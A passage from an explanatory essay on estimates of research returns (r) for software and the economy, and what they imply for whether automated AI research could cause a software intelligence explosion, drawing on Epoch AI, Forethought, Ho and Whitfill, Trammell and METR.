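The prior interval for r ran from 0.027 to 37.5, so its upper end was about 1,400 times its lower end. After a single observation, the upper end is only 3 to 13 times the lower end. The separate exponents remain uncertain. For computer vision, the interval for λ still runs from 0.29 to 6.02.

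Some of this precision comes from the prior for θ. Erdil and colleagues had to assume a normal starting pace of progress, which they based on r and the growth in the number of authors. Since progress slower than the assumed pace tends to lower r, a faster assumed pace would have lowered the estimates. They describe the choice as quite significant.

The author counts probably matter more. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues counted only people whose papers also concerned deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks. That group was small in 2012, and the naive ratio of 1.45 implies that it grew by about 64% a year. Computer vision as a whole is much older and presumably grew more slowly. If its number of authors had grown by 20% a year, the naive ratio would be 4.6. One growth figure per field is not enough to tell which count explains progress better, and Erdil and colleagues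 present the results as conditional on having chosen well.

All four medians are above one. Epoch AI says in its post that this is not statistically significant, which is fair for three of the fields. But the whole interval for SAT solvers is above one, so the probability that r exceeds one in that field is more than 95% under the model and its priors.

The SAT result is open to doubt because Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time behind it rather than measuring it. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider had written in the abstract of a 2020 paper that better algorithms had done at least as much for SAT solving as better hardware, and Erdil and colleagues combined this with the usual two-year doubling time for Moore's law. "At least as much" could mean that the algorithms improved faster than that, which would raise r. But transistor counts are an uncertain guide to how much faster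 a solver runs on a new computer. If hardware had doubled solving speed only every four years, and algorithms had matched it, the naive ratio would fall from 4.17 to about 2.1. A proportional shift in the 90% interval would put its lower end at about 0.64.

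## Which growth conclusions depend on the estimate

The estimates so far put r at about 0.25 for the US economy, 0.83 for Stockfish and between 1.1 and 3.5 for the other kinds of software. How much these differences matter depends on the forecast. Better software alone can make AI progress accelerate only if r exceeds one, whereas the whole economy can accelerate with any r above zero if machines replace all human labour.

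### When AI does the research on fixed hardware

Suppose that AI systems do all AI research and the stock of computing hardware, c, stays the same. Let A be the amount of research work that one unit of computing delivers. Epoch AI then sets research effort, I, equal to c × A, because software that runs twice as efficiently supplies twice as many automated researchers. Substituting this into the Jones law of motion gives

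(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × (cA)^λ = θc^λ × A^(λ−β)

If r is above one, meaning λ is larger than β, better software raises its own growth rate. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. In the equation, A then grows faster than exponentially and becomes infinite at a finite date, though real progress would run into physical limits first. If r is below one, progress continues but slows down.

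Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses an example to show where the threshold comes from. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and progress is accelerating. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress is slowing. The pace stays constant if it takes four papers, twice as many as the first doubling, which corresponds to an r of one.

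Close to the threshold, slowing and accelerating growth look much alike for years. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 0.40 and β = 0.48, roughly the Stockfish values, each doubling takes about 6% longer than the last. Swapping the two values makes each doubling about 5% shorter than the last. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings (a thousandfold improvement) take 6.5 years when growth is slowing and 3.9 years when it is accelerating, compared with five years at a constant pace.

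How quickly progress speeds up depends on the difference between λ and β, which r alone does not determine. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) averaged Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI and got λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they calculated that progress would be ten times as fast about 1.5 years after full automation.

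Ho and Whitfill themselves consider a λ above one unrealistic. Keeping r at about 1.39 but lowering λ to one lengthens the 1.5 years to almost two, and lowering λ to 0.4 lengthens it to about four and a half. Since the data usually determine r more precisely than the separate exponents, they are better evidence of whether an explosion would happen than of when it would happen.

### When machines also do the rest of the work

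In an appendix to their survey, Erdil and colleagues apply the same law to a whole economy. Output is Y = A × K^α, where K is capital and α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. The number of workers stays constant, the economy reinvests a fixed share of its output, and research effort grows in proportion to capital.

In steady growth, capital and output grow at the same rate, g_K, so the output equation gives g_K = g_A + α × g_K. The Jones law gives g_A = r × g_K. Combining them,

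g_K = (r + α) × g_K

The growth rate can stay constant above zero only if r + α equals one. If the sum is larger, the growth rate rises to infinity in finite time. If it is smaller, the growth rate gradually falls towards zero.

With an r of 0.25 and an α of 0.35, roughly capital's share of income today, the sum is 0.60, which is below one, so growth does not explode. If machines could replace all labour, α would be one, because twice as many machines would produce twice as much. Any positive r would then be enough for explosive growth. Partial automation could also be enough, since with an r of 0.25, α only has to exceed 0.75.

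Epoch AI considers accelerating growth likely if AI automates research while the stock of computing also grows, but stresses that acceleration from software alone requires much more. The first conclusion depends on r being positive, which the US productivity series alone could not establish. Whether the American r is 0.25 or 0.32 would affect the timing but hardly matters for the conclusion itself. The conclusion also assumes that land, energy and raw materials never become scarce enough to keep α well below one.

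### Does r exceed one for AI software?

Forethought, a research organisation, thinks r is probably above 1 today, with a best guess of about 1 to 4. It gives most weight to Epoch AI's median of 1.4 for computer vision, and checks this against algorithms in general. The median efficiency gain for algorithms on large problems was 28% a year, while programming employment and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4. Forethought then raises its estimate because such figures miss entirely new abilities and improvements made after a model's initial training. It suggests each of these might double r, but has no direct measurement of either.

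Holding hardware fixed, however, lowers the estimate. Past researchers had more and more computing power for experiments, and could look for easy improvements at each new scale. Forethought therefore reduces its range to about 0.5 to 2, and considers an explosion reasonably likely but far from certain.

Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that its estimates were consistent with a software explosion but were not strong evidence for one. It gave most weight to Stockfish, where r is slightly below one, and warned that software might not keep improving without better hardware. The two organisations start from the same estimates but differ mainly in which field they consider most relevant and how they adjust for what the estimates leave out.

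The threshold of one applies to the compute needed to run AI systems, because that determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of hardware can supply. But the computer vision estimate measures the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement learning estimate measures how much practice a program needs. Chan and colleagues point out that more efficient training produces more capable systems rather than more of them. The same threshold then applies only if research output rises in proportion to training efficiency, which they call a questionable assumption. The estimates for Stockfish, SAT solvers and linear programming solvers do measure the compute needed to run a program, but none of these programs could do AI research.

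Ho and Whitfill estimated r for language models in November 2025 and got very different results from two measures of research effort. They found a median of 1.89 (90% interval 1.07 to 3.21) when they measured effort by the number of published papers. This count leaves out work in neighbouring fields. Language models rely on residual connections, for example, which owe much to computer vision research.

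Their other measure combined the staff and computing of one laboratory, OpenAI. Software efficiency grew by about 1.1 a year in logarithmic terms (roughly a tripling), OpenAI's computing by 1.3 and its staff by 0.85. They gave computing a weight of 0.67, based on its share of research spending, and staff the remaining 0.33:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Counting staff alone would have given an r of 1.29, so including computing moved the estimate below one. But this measure leaves out academic research, which OpenAI also builds on. If academic research grew more slowly than OpenAI's, including it would raise r again.

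### If research also needs computing

Even an r well above one may not be enough for acceleration if computing is fixed. Ho and Whitfill consider a case in which research effort is proportional to computing^(2/3) × labour^(1/3). With computing fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies research effort by only 2^(1/3), an increase of about 26%. Acceleration then requires r/3 > 1, so r would have to exceed three.

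| Ho and Whitfill's estimate | r | One third of r, to compare with one |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, from papers | 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) | 0.63 (0.36 to 1.07) |
| Computer vision, from papers | 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09) | 0.42 (0.24 to 0.70) |
| Language models, from OpenAI's staff and computing | 0.96 | 0.32 |

All the central estimates now fall short, and only the top of the interval for language models still exceeds one. This result depends on how easily labour can replace computing, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. The formula above assumes an elasticity of one. If it is higher, enough extra labour can make up for the missing computing, and the threshold for r returns to one. If it is lower, fixed computing limits research effort however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate only if each discovery made the next one easier (a negative β).

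Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. A firm that could easily substitute computing for labour should have bought much more computing per employee as computing became cheaper relative to wages. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would mean that labour could also replace computing fairly easily.

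They then assumed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest current models. Computing became cheaper, but these experiments became more expensive because the models grew so quickly. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

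Neither figure is reliable enough to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one per firm and year, and had to guess many of the wages. They also lacked data on computing for research, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing for training. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments a firm could run. The second version depends on that number, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

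The disagreement is whether small experiments are informative enough. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much compute. More efficient software would also let researchers run more experiments of a given size on the same hardware. That doesn't help in Whitfill and Wu's second version, because better software makes the largest models and the experiments grow together, and the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same.

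### What r leaves out

The Jones law also places no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so with enough of them it allows any amount of progress in an afternoon. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. In his example of a robot factory, no number of engineers with today's tools could double productivity in ten minutes, because they have to build and test some improvements before they can start on others. A constant λ below one accounts for duplicated work, but still lets progress become arbitrarily fast as the number of researchers grows.

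Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, adds a ceiling on the amount of research that people or machines can do in parallel. Better tools for dividing and coordinating work raise this ceiling, but nobody has yet measured how fast it rises. If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual threshold for r still applies. If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology itself, growth still explodes, but later. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. An r above one therefore no longer guarantees an explosion on fixed hardware, though an r below one still rules it out.

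Tadepalli replaces the single threshold with two. AI systems must become cheaper to run, and they must take over the tasks that only humans can do now. He calculates a ratio like r for each process, and both ratios must exceed one. Falling costs alone are not enough, because the remaining human tasks eventually become a bottleneck. A wider range of abilities is also not enough on its own, because the same hardware then has to cover more tasks.

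For running costs, the ratio of yearly growth in efficiency to growth in staff at leading laboratories, both in logarithmic terms, is 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. For the range of tasks, the central ratio is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. This ratio is inferred from tests of how long a task AI can complete, run by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

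Tadepalli then drew 200,000 sets of inputs from their plausible ranges, and 49% of them produced an explosion. He cautions that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence. Knowing the growth rate of efficiency exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

The four estimates of efficiency growth that he combines run from about 9% a year to more than 200%. The lowest estimate would give a ratio of only 0.1. It leaves out improvements whose gains grow with training compute, and those may be the hardest to repeat on fixed hardware.

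The 45% figure also reflects the narrow range that Tadepalli allows for research effort. He mentions that research and engineering staff across the AI sector grow by only about 23% a year. Using that growth rate would raise the ratio for running costs above four. Counting experimental computing as well as laboratory staff would lower it to 0.8.

A single r for software also leaves out what other industries contribute. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these effects together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years. An r below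 one for software would not rule out an explosion once hardware and the rest of the economy can respond.

### Speed-ups inside AI laboratories

AI systems already do part of the research at the companies that build them. With only broad human supervision, AI completed 1% of Anthropic's research and development work in March 2026 and 26% by August, according to a company report that Chan and colleagues cite. In November, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research.

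This is evidence that extra research effort speeds up progress, but it doesn't show that r exceeds one. Under the Jones law, when AI adds to research effort, the growth rate rises immediately for any positive λ. With a λ of 0.4, 5.7 times the effort would double the pace. The value of β doesn't affect this initial rise, because A has not yet changed. If effort then stopped growing, a β of 0.48 would cancel the speed-up after about two doublings of A. Showing that r exceeds one would require the pace to keep rising through better software alone, with hardware and human staff held constant, and Anthropic's computing was not constant.

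According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code. That doesn't show that r is below one. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, so AI may not yet have added much to total research effort.

Experiments could test some of the missing pieces separately. Besides randomised computing budgets, Ho and Whitfill want researchers to check whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones, and how much software progress comes from better data. If most of that progress comes from better data, they would consider an explosion less likely. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for the same length of time. The results would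 show how many agents can work on a problem before extra ones mostly repeat the others' work, and how far better coordination tools can raise that number.
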